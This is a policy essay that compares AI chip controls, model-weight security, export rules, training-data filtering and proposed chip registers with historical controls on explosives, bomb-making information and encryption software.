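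Terrorism also varied greatly from year to year. Sandler reproduces State Department counts of 125 transnational incidents in 1968, 558 in 1972, 345 in 1973 and 530 in 1978. Swings that large make it difficult to attribute six or seven attacks to a change at airports. The fall in hijackings is much easier to attribute to the detectors, because they were aimed at that one kind of attack.

A count of incidents also gives a kidnapping the same weight as the seizure of a full airliner, so it can't show whether people were safer. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that terrorists who bypassed protected buildings and attacked people instead may have caused fewer recorded incidents but greater harm to people.

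### Is displacement inevitable?

Criminologists who study ordinary crime have found that displacement is far from inevitable. Protecting one place sometimes reduces crime in unprotected places nearby, an effect they call a "diffusion of benefits." A burglar who sees new locks on some houses may not know which others have them, or may decide the whole street isn't worth the trouble.

Similarly, terrorists may have attacked more American targets abroad after the attacks of 11 September 2001 if targets at home became harder to hit. Sandler, writing in 2003, had reason to worry about this. Terrorists had attacked American interests 111 times in 1998 and 200 times in 2000, though there were no transnational attacks on American soil in either year.

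Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, later tested whether the new security measures had pushed attacks abroad and did not find the expected increase. Their results suggest that the measures affected targets both inside and outside the United States. The effects of these measures are hard to separate from those of the wars and intelligence operations of the same years, but the result counts against a simple rule that every attack prevented in one place happens in another.

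The mixed results make sense if displacement depends on how well the alternative serves the attacker's purpose. Someone who wants hostages for publicity can seize a building almost as easily as an airliner, but someone who wants to bring down an airliner has fewer alternatives. A company that cannot buy AI chips is more like the hostage-taker, because it wants a capable model and doesn't much care how it gets one. It can use the chips it already has more efficiently, train its model on a stronger model's outputs, or use worse chips.

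### How fast AI is getting cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. They train smaller models to do what once required larger ones, or design a model so that only part of it runs on each question. This progress is hard to control because much of it consists of ideas, which a company can publish or an employee can take to a new job.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates how quickly the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell on five standard tests (benchmarks) covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 model. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a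 question.

Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. The cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when that level is new, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), dates the measured trend from 2023, though coarser evidence goes back to 2021.

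Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one set of results in which costs fell about 3-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 24.5-fold on another. It also cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, gets a much lower figure from a different method. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality. Over 2025 and 2026, prices fell by 0.73 log points, or about 2.1-fold, a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models that reason at length before answering used up the savings. Zhu also found that the result depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models but moved the estimated price trend by 0.49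 log points a year.

Roodman and Bye measure the lowest cost of reaching an old score, while Zhu's task measure tracks what buyers pay for work as they actually do it. The lowest cost is probably the better measure for controls on misuse, because a person with few chips has a strong reason to look for the cheapest method.

### What a fixed limit permits after two years

Legal thresholds don't change automatically as AI gets more efficient. The American rule on remote access, for example, requires a license above the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The table shows how many of today's chips it would take to match what 760 chips could do in one and two years, at various rates of efficiency improvement.

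| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | 9,900 | 128,000 |
| 8.5-fold (the same, without cheaper hardware) | 6,500 | 55,000 |
| 3-fold (for illustration) | 2,300 | 6,800 |
| 2.1-fold (Zhu, adjusted for quality) | 1,600 | 3,300 |
| None (Zhu, price per completed task) | 760 | 760 |

In the top row, 760 chips would do the work of 9,900 after one year. Training a leading model today takes about that many at the low end. After two years, the 760 chips would do the work of more chips than a large training run now uses.

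That is almost certainly too much, because part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper hardware, which doesn't let anyone do more with a fixed number of chips. Roodman and Bye say the price of AI has fallen six times as fast as the price of compute. If they are comparing growth rates, which fits their figures for batteries and electricity, compute gets about 1.5 times cheaper a year. Dividing 13 by 1.5 gives the table's second row. Even that figure partly reflects lower profit margins and prices that investors may be subsidizing.

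A more serious problem is that all of these figures except the illustrative one measure the cost of running a model, not of training it. The two costs can even move in opposite directions, since a developer can use more chips to train a small model for much longer than usual so that its users need fewer chips to run it. The table's first two rows are more relevant to someone who wants to run a finished model than to someone who wants to train one. Even for running a model, a lower cost per question doesn't reduce the minimum number of chips unless the model also needs less memory.

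The way a rule measures chips can add to the problem. The American threshold counts processing power, but running a model also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. On average, each unit of processing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent use as a year before.

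A government could lower the threshold as efficiency improves, but not for long. If efficiency improved 13-fold a year, a limit of 760 chips would have to fall to 58 after one year and to fewer than five after two. At 3-fold a year, it would have to fall to about 250 and then 84. Each cut would bring many more honest customers under the rules, much as banning the next fertilizer affects more farmers.

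### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can partly replace chips because the stronger model's owner has already used a great deal of computing power to train it to give good answers. The developer still needs chips to train its own model, but it can skip some of the trial and error.

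Distillation is common, and companies also use it on their own models. The dispute is about developers who distill a competitor's model without permission. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that the Chinese company Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

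Kimi K3 attracted attention because it came close to the leading American models although Moonshot had much less computing power, as Yu (2026) reports in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot would have depended on American chips and on an American model that took many more chips to train, and without either one the result might have been worse. K3 would then be weaker evidence against chip limits than many people would assume. These are accusations from a government that wants to justify its controls, so they need more support than a post on social media.

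Unlike the IRA's substitutes, distillation depends on access to the leading company's models. Dynamite makers had no say over who bought fertilizer, but Anthropic and OpenAI can limit who uses their models and look for customers who seem to be collecting answers in bulk. These measures seem to work to some extent. The Chinese company Z.AI missed its November 2026 target for releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

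Together, these safeguards and the chip rules resemble the many-chemical strategy, in which controls on one route make controls on another more useful. The resemblance is imperfect because no one can control every route. On 23 November, with its flagship model delayed, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, or weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true, Z.AI partly made up for its shortage of chips and of answers from other companies' models with better engineering.

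### Using worse chips

A developer can also make up for worse chips by using more of them. Ten chips that each run at a tenth of a good chip's speed can in theory do the same work, but in practice they do less because they spend more time exchanging data. They also usually need more electricity and space. Substitution is easier for someone running a finished model, because separate copies of the model can answer separate questions without exchanging data.

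China's own chips are the main alternative to Nvidia's, but their supply is limited. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's Ascend chips, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A comparison of two sites is weak evidence about national totals, but it suggests that domestic chips are still far from replacing Nvidia's.

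Worse chips, somewhat like the low-nitrogen fertilizer of 1972, make the job slower and more expensive but not impossible. The added expense matters more in AI, though. Sandler notes that the bomb that damaged the World Trade Center in 1993 cost only about $400, so even a tenfold increase in price would not have stopped the attackers. A large training run costs far more, and a tenfold increase could make it too expensive for most companies.

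### Do chip limits still bind?

The best sign that limits on chips still make a difference, even with so many substitutes available, is that Chinese companies go to great trouble to get around them. Few would take the risks of smuggling if they could easily do without the chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips were smuggled into China through Malaysia.

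The companies' own plans are more direct evidence. Moonshot now releases a major model about every six months. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects the gap between releases to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Z.AI had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, but one of those people said the new restrictions could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

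These are forecasts from unnamed people, made within days of the American rule taking effect on 19 November. Moonshot's forecast depends on a complete loss of access, but the rule allows licenses and small rentals. The forecasts could be biased in either direction, because companies may exaggerate the harm from a rule they want changed, while those that depend on investors have a reason to play down their problems.

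The effect of a longer interval depends on how good the later releases are. If Moonshot still caught up as far as before with each new model, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, a modest loss. If each model brought only the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at half its present speed and fall another six months behind every year.

A training run that takes 60 days on 10,000 chips would take about 790 days on 760 chips. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed by a factor of three each year. A company with 760 chips could then wait a year and finish the run in about 263 days, for a total of 628 days. Waiting two years would take longer, about 818 days in total. Even with its best plan, the company would get the model roughly 19 months after a competitor who started today with 10,000 chips, and the competitor would have used those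 months to build something better.

### Delay and denial

The waiting company in this example eventually gets its model, so the limit delays it. Denial would mean that it never got the model. Until a delay ends, it looks the same as denial. In 1985, for example, an observer might have thought that Britain had largely solved the problem of fertilizer bombs. Most of the evidence on chips points to delay, and to a much shorter one than the 19 years in Northern Ireland.

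For many capabilities, the delay may be about a year or less. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open-weight models that can run on a single consumer graphics chip were at most about a year behind the leading models on several measures. Chip controls generally don't cover such consumer hardware. Test scores can overstate small models' abilities, since these models may do worse on long or unfamiliar tasks, so the real delay is probably longer for some kinds of misuse. But it would be unwise to rely only on limiting access to data center chips to keep a capability rare for a decade.

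Whether a delay is useful depends on the purpose of the control. In a contest between states, the gap between them is what matters. A control that delays each new generation of a rival's models by a year can keep the rival a year behind indefinitely, although its models keep improving. A government that wants to hold an advantage over China may therefore count chip controls as a success even though they deny China nothing permanently.

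How far a model trails the leading ones matters much less for catastrophic misuse. A model that can help a small group carry out a devastating attack will be just as capable two years later, when more people can run it, even if the leading companies have something far better by then. Likewise, a truck bomb of the kind used in 1995 would do as much damage today.

A delay can still prevent harm, rather than just postpone it, if people use the time to protect the targets. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, restricting it to a few responsible companies for a year may allow enough time to find and repair many of those flaws. Attackers who get the model later would then have fewer flaws to exploit. Delay helps less where protection is slow. For example, a year isn't long enough to replace old equipment in thousands of hospitals and power stations.

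Each bomb maker in Northern Ireland needed the skill to get around the fertilizer limit, or a colleague who had it, but a single developer that gets around a chip limit can publish its model's weights for everyone else to use.

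## Can model weights be controlled like a physical material?

A company that holds the only copies of a model's weights can guard them much as an army guards a store of explosives. Once someone else has the file, most methods for controlling explosives no longer work on the weights, because there is no fixed quantity to count or recover. The closer precedents for a published model are information that governments have tried to restrict, such as bomb-making instructions and encryption software.

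### What copying changes

In Northern Ireland in the 1990s, police escorted commercial explosives from a central store to the customer, watched the customer use them, and made sure none were left over, according to the National Research Council's *Limiting Criminal Access to Explosives and Precursor Chemicals* (1998). They could do this because a stick of explosive is in only one place at a time and is destroyed when it goes off. Seizures work for the same reason. When French authorities seized two tons of explosive bound for Ireland in 1987, the IRA had two tons less to use.

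A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so the stock audits that reveal missing chips would not detect the theft. If the police later seize the thief's computer, they can't tell how many other copies exist.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US export rule, warns that people can send stolen weights anywhere in the world "instantaneously." For a large model that is a slight exaggeration. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte:

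- The file is 1 trillion bytes, or one terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits.
- A one-gigabit line carries 1 billion bits a second.
- The transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes.

Many offices and some homes have a line that fast. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. At one byte per parameter, sending the model over such a line would take a little over six hours. Each recipient can then pass it on. If everyone with a copy sent it to one other person every six hours, a single copy would become 16 in a day and 256 in two.

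A developer can do little once its model weights leak, as Meta found in 2023. That February, it offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access and agreed to its terms. Within about a week, someone had posted them publicly. Meta sent takedown requests to websites but could not reach the copies on people's own computers. That July, it published the next version for almost anyone to download.

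Files also don't decay. Explosia gives new Semtex a shelf life of five years, whereas a model file works as well after 20 years as on the first day. The remaining physical limit is the hardware needed to run the model, which for one copy is a few dozen chips at most.

### Keeping the file inside the lab

The comparison with explosives works fairly well for weights that a developer keeps to itself, where the main danger is theft. According to the National Research Council, British rules in the 1990s required an explosives store to have an alarm or regular patrols. A lab can similarly keep its weights on a few closely monitored machines and limit access to a few people.

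The best-known attempt to say how much protection is enough is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues wrote for the research organization RAND in 2024. They identified 38 ways in which an attacker might get hold of weights, and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should usually stop:

| Security level | Attacker the lab should withstand | Rough resources for one operation |
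|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

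Nevo and colleagues thought no lab could reach the fifth level without new research and help from governments. The industry has changed a great deal since 2024, so the levels are now more useful as a vocabulary for discussing security than as a description of current practice.

Anthropic gave one of the more specific accounts of a lab's defenses in May 2025, when it tightened security for its Claude Opus 4 model. It listed more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve any access to the weights. The company aimed to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but did not claim to stop the most sophisticated ones, such as a state with agents among the staff. That falls around RAND's third level. Outsiders can't verify such a claim the way an inspector can check the lock on an explosives store.

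One of those controls uses the size of the file as a defense. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The arithmetic for a one-terabyte model shows why this helps:

| Outgoing speed | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

At the lowest speed, security staff have three months to notice the transfer. The limit must still let through the answers a lab's customers pay for, but these are text and use very little data. Limiting the speed is one of the few methods that make a file behave like a heavy object, and it becomes more effective as models get bigger. It doesn't guard against staff who have a legitimate reason to move the file.

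The case of Google engineer Linwei Ding suggests that efforts to prevent theft should focus on insiders. According to US prosecutors, Ding began uploading confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centers to a personal account in May 2022, and the company didn't discover the uploads for more than a year. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Ding took designs rather than model weights, but both can be stolen by copying, which leaves the owner's files in place.

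### How far behind are the published models?

Guarding a lab's weights keeps a capability rare only until another developer publishes an equally good model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long that takes. For each major open-weight release, it counts the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on an index of AI tests to the day the open model's weights became public.

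| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 |

These releases run from 2024 to December 2026, and the gap has no obvious trend from one release to the next. Between releases it grows, because closed models keep improving while a published file stays the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

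The gap may be wider for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills and found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about the same as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Stewart repeated the figure on 23 October, so the comparison predates the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. Mozilla calculates that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can at any given time, and that this length is doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though trends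 fitted to a few models often fail to hold. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI and so has a reason to present open models as strong, but its estimate of the lag is close to the four months it cites from Epoch AI.

All of these figures count from a closed model's public release. Labs may have had equally good models in private before that, as Raschka points out, so the time between a capability's first appearance and its publication may be longer.

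With a lag of two to seven months, a small group planning an attack seems to have little reason to steal model weights. It would need the skills to rob a well-defended company, and could get something similar by waiting. A rival state may find a lead of a few months very valuable, particularly if it can steal a model the lab has not released. Weight security is therefore mostly a defense against states, at least as long as other developers keep publishing their weights.

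### The export control on weights

The United States wrote one rule that treated model weights as a controlled good. American export law gives each controlled item a code, called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The Biden administration created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced models in its last week, in January 2025. It was the first export control on weights in American law, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

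The code covered closed models whose training took 10²⁶ operations or more. 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would take about a month to perform that many operations. The code also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad, if the companies used chips made with American technology.

Sending such weights to another country would have required a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security was inconsistent about how it would decide applications. It said in its overview that it would start from a presumption of denial in every case, meaning it would refuse unless the applicant persuaded it otherwise. But its detailed provisions called for a presumption of approval for 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based in the United States or one of those places could have stored weights in most other countries without a license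 if they met certain security conditions.

The rule was this strict because weights can be copied. A terrorist organization that got them once could have the model's abilities permanently, and after even one diversion "it would be difficult to prevent further dissemination across the world." The rule did not restrict customers abroad from using a model over a network, since the weights stay with the developer.

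Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that controls on weights leave a gap because a foreign user may be able to get dangerous information by asking the model for it. The Law Reform Institute tested this by asking models from four American developers plain questions about weapons on the US government's list of controlled arms. Every model gave information that probably needed an export license in at least one category. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were right. After such a conversation, a company can improve its safeguards or close the user's account, but neither step works against someone who has their own copy of the weights.

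### How the rule treated published weights

ECCN 4E091 did not apply to published weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security excluded them because it knew of no open-weight model that had reached 10²⁶ operations, judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and thought that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. As examples of who benefits, it mentioned small research groups that study safety and small companies that build translation tools. Users could also train a published model further without a license for the result, up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations used in the original training, whichever was higher.

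A second exemption, with larger consequences, released any closed model that was less capable than the best open-weight one, because nobody would bother to divert a model when a better one was free. That is sensible, but it means that whoever publishes the best open-weight model determines how much the rule covers.

By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model released 93 days earlier. Had the rule been in force on 3 December 2026, it would have covered roughly the last three months of closed releases, plus any unreleased models. Moonshot, a Chinese company, would in effect have exempted every older American model from American export controls. The exact cutoff might have differed, because the rule used its own way of comparing models.

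None of this was tested, because the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticized the rule for burdening companies and damaging relations with dozens of countries it had put in a second tier. Those criticisms were mainly about the limits on chips, and the announcement did not discuss weights separately.

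ECCN 4E091 itself stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule restricting remote access to chips also removed the code. The government never enforced it, so it shows how officials thought about the problem but not whether a license requirement would have stopped weights from leaving the country.

According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on publishing model weights in summer 2026 and decided against it. Such a ban would have gone much further than ECCN 4E091.

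### Bomb-making instructions

People can also copy bomb-making instructions without limit, and the United States has had longer to decide what to do about them. A 1996 law, passed after the Oklahoma City bombing, required the Justice Department to study the question. The department's *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information* (April 1997) found that anyone who wanted instructions could easily get them from books, magazines or the internet. A quick search of the Library of Congress alone found at least 50 publications largely devoted to the subject. Bombers had used such material, and the police thought it mattered.

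The department nevertheless did not propose to ban the publications. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most publishing, even of dangerous facts. The department concluded that the government could punish two narrower kinds of conduct, and Congress followed its advice in 1999 with a law known as 18 U.S.C. 842(p). It is a crime to:

- teach or distribute information about making a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction, intending that someone use it for a federal crime of violence
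- give such information to a particular person, knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime

The maximum sentence is 20 years. There have been few prosecutions. In 2003 Sherman Austin, who ran an anarchist website, received a year in prison. In 2020 Jarrett Smith, a soldier, received two and a half years for giving instructions to people online, including an undercover agent.

Civil courts have made a similar distinction. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. Without that concession, the families would have had a much harder case.

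A developer who publishes weights would almost never break a law like 842(p). Moonshot surely knows that some of the people who download its model will misuse it, but it doesn't intend them to and doesn't know who they are. Such a law would apply to someone who fine-tunes a model for a friend who is planning an attack. Under export law, the government can fine an exporter who had no bad intent, but that law exempts information that anyone can get. Both kinds of law are therefore weakest when a developer gives the weights to everyone.

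There are good reasons to treat a model differently from a manual. A manual is the same for every reader and can't explain what went wrong. Just Security compares a capable model to an "on-demand technical consultant" that can revise a design and troubleshoot. In Northern Ireland, the 1972 limit on fertilizer stopped the least skilled bomb makers because the remaining way to make a bomb took technical work. A model that could guide a beginner through such work would remove much of the limit's benefit, which a manual seldom does.

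Developers can also test how dangerous a model is before they publish its weights. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, it trained versions of the larger one to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and hacking. It found that they still fell short of its closed model, o3, and went ahead with the release. Someone writing a chemistry textbook has no comparable test. Because developers can measure the danger, a law could reasonably ask more of them, by requiring the test before publication instead of relying on proof of bad intent after an attack.

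The counterargument is that bomb-making instructions were already widely available by 1997, yet large bombings stayed rare in the United States. Most would-be bombers evidently lacked something other than information. A model's help matters most for attacks where know-how is the main obstacle. Know-how may be the main obstacle for some biological weapons, and it plainly is for much hacking, where the attacker needs no materials.

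### Encryption software

Until the 1990s, the United States tried to keep strong encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, from leaving the country by classifying it as a munition. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and people abroad were soon using it. The federal government investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

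Courts then began to rule that encryption source code was protected speech, most clearly in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Meanwhile, American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors, and online shops needed encryption to protect their customers. In January 2000 the government let companies export most encryption products after a review, and let people post source code publicly if they notified it. The government had kept strict controls in place for nearly nine years after PGP's release but never recovered the program.

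Once published, weights resemble encryption software, but they are much harder to produce. A good programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics on an ordinary computer, so governments had no production step to control. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so it is a step governments could control. The case for treating weights as speech is also less clear than for source code, because nobody writes or reads weights the way programmers write and read code.

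### Less explosive fertilizer, less dangerous models

A manufacturer can make a product less dangerous before it leaves the factory, even if nobody can retrieve it afterward. Governments have long wanted a fertilizer that feeds crops but is hard to make into a bomb. Britain tried a version of this in 1972 by limiting the nitrogen in Northern Ireland's fertilizer, which hampered the IRA for 19 years.

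The 1998 National Research Council study also looked for an additive that would make ammonium nitrate impossible to detonate, and found none to recommend. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, announced a safer formula in 2013 and gave up its patent rights so that anyone could make it. No such product has displaced ordinary ammonium nitrate. A reformulated fertilizer has to be cheap and effective for millions of farmers and also withstand deliberate attempts to undo the change.

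Open-weight developers have the same two problems. Most safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests but leaves the knowledge in place, and the Bureau of Industry and Security notes that such safeguards are easier to remove with access to the weights. Developers also can't see how a downloaded model is used. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, argue that when people run capable models on their own hardware, nobody can detect misuse or verify what the model is for, so a system based on nuclear inspections is no longer sufficient. They overstate how easy it is to run the largest models, which need one or more servers, but they are right that an inspector has nothing to inspect once a buyer has lawfully obtained a server.

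Data filtering is meant to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. Before training, the developer runs software over the collected text, removes whatever the software flags, and trains the model on the rest.

The most thorough public test of filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance*, which Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues published in August 2025. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. They used a list of suspicious terms to find documents that might help someone make a biological weapon, then used a program to choose which of these to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

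The filtered models knew far less about the dangerous biology and did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of the relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Filtering did not help when the researchers included the missing information with the question, as a search tool might. The 300 million tokens were also only about 0.05% of the models' original training text, so a group with more text and more chips could presumably train them further.

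Other results point the same way, with differences of degree:

- Anthropic reported in August 2025 that filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced a model's accuracy on harmful questions by about a third, with little effect on ordinary tasks.
- Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to neighboring subjects. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the compute.

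Rathi and Radford also found that filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because their models were tiny by commercial standards. It is uncertain whether this holds for models hundreds of times larger, which can infer more of the removed material from the remaining data.

### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of a full-scale model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

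The filter doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% of the test to 19%. But an attacker cares more about the successes, and the filtered model still scored 48 percentage points higher than its predecessor. Without the filter it would have scored 57.5 points higher, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. These figures come from a single test, which Moonshot reported on its own model, but a company that wanted to impress regulators would be unlikely to report so small a reduction if it had a larger one.

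Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Finding bugs to fix them takes most of the same skills as finding bugs to exploit them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises major advances in coding, and the company could not have removed everything useful to a hacker without giving up some of those advances. Ammonium nitrate poses a similar problem, because the nitrogen that makes it useful to farmers is also part of what makes it dangerous. Instructions for growing a particular pathogen are easier to leave out because few customers will ever ask for them.

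Defenders also lose something, because repairing software flaws takes the same skills as exploiting them, and a small company that can't afford a leading closed model may rely on an open one. If the filter makes an open model worse at both, the net effect depends on whether attackers or defenders have better alternatives. Large companies can usually buy access to a closed model. Criminals can try to buy access too, but they risk losing the account.

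Moonshot made these cuts voluntarily, amid growing alarm about AI-powered cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). In 1972 the authorities in Northern Ireland could impose their limit on all fertilizer sold there, but no government can impose a filter on every developer whose model its citizens can download. A competitor that skips the filter also gets a model that scores better on tests.

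The timing of a filter also matters more than the timing of a new fertilizer formula. When a manufacturer switches to a safer formula, farmers use up the old stock within a season or two, but old models stay in circulation. That does little harm while they are weak, as Kimi K3 was at hacking. But if one developer publishes a very capable model without a filter, attackers can keep using it however carefully everyone filters later models.

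## Which AI proposals do these precedents support?

Nobody can take back a published model, so most proposals for controlling AI would act earlier, on the chips, the training run or the decision to publish. Several of these proposals have a closer precedent in the history of explosives than in that of nuclear weapons, the comparison supporters usually make.

Some proposals are meant to keep AI away from terrorists, while others are meant to prevent governments and companies from building systems that people might lose control of. The bombing cases are much better evidence for judging the first kind.

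### A register of chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register of AI chips. Chipmakers would report how many chips they make, what the chips can do and who buys them. A central database would track each chip by its identifier and record its location, declared use and every change of owner. Auditors would visit large data centers, sometimes without warning. The body running the system would probably have no power over governments, so national customs agencies would have to seize undeclared chips, and countries that supply chipmaking tools could refuse to sell to violators.

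The nearest precedent is how police in Northern Ireland handled commercial explosives in the 1990s, when they escorted deliveries and watched customers use up the explosives. Without custody records for Libya's Semtex, estimates of the stock still differ by hundreds of tons. Both cases support starting a register early and having someone check the entries. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that custody records could become symbolic without routine checks.

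Chips are easier to track individually than explosives, but police in Northern Ireland were monitoring a small local trade, while chipmakers sell millions of AI chips a year worldwide. A register of AI chips would therefore have to rely mostly on automatic reports, with inspectors checking only a sample.

Registering only new chips would be simpler and would soon cover most chips, but it would leave the old ones unmonitored. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) objects that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. This is right for any danger that takes a fixed number of chips. Ten thousand hidden chips could train the same model whether the rest of the world had 15 million chips or 150 million.

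Scher and colleagues don't expect voluntary declarations to work, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. Governments would have to find undeclared chips through intelligence agencies, electricity records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

### A pause button in the hardware

A register doesn't stop anyone from using a chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who include a member of the campaign group PauseAI, would add ways to halt any training run above a set size. They call the whole system a "Compute Pause Button" and mention 10²⁵ operations as a possible first limit. Besides licenses, export controls and production quotas, the system would use changes to the chips themselves:

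| Method | How it would work | Estimated time to develop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation cap | A sealed supervisor processor counts calculations and halts the run at the limit | Several years | The hardware does not exist yet |
| Offline license | A chip gets a budget of operations and stops until its owner obtains a new license | Within a year, using firmware | Firmware offers little protection against tampering |
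| Networking limit | Only a small group of chips can exchange data quickly | Under a year | New training methods need far less data exchange |
| Model locking | The chip encrypts new weights, and an oversight body holds the key | One to five years | The developer can still misuse its own model |

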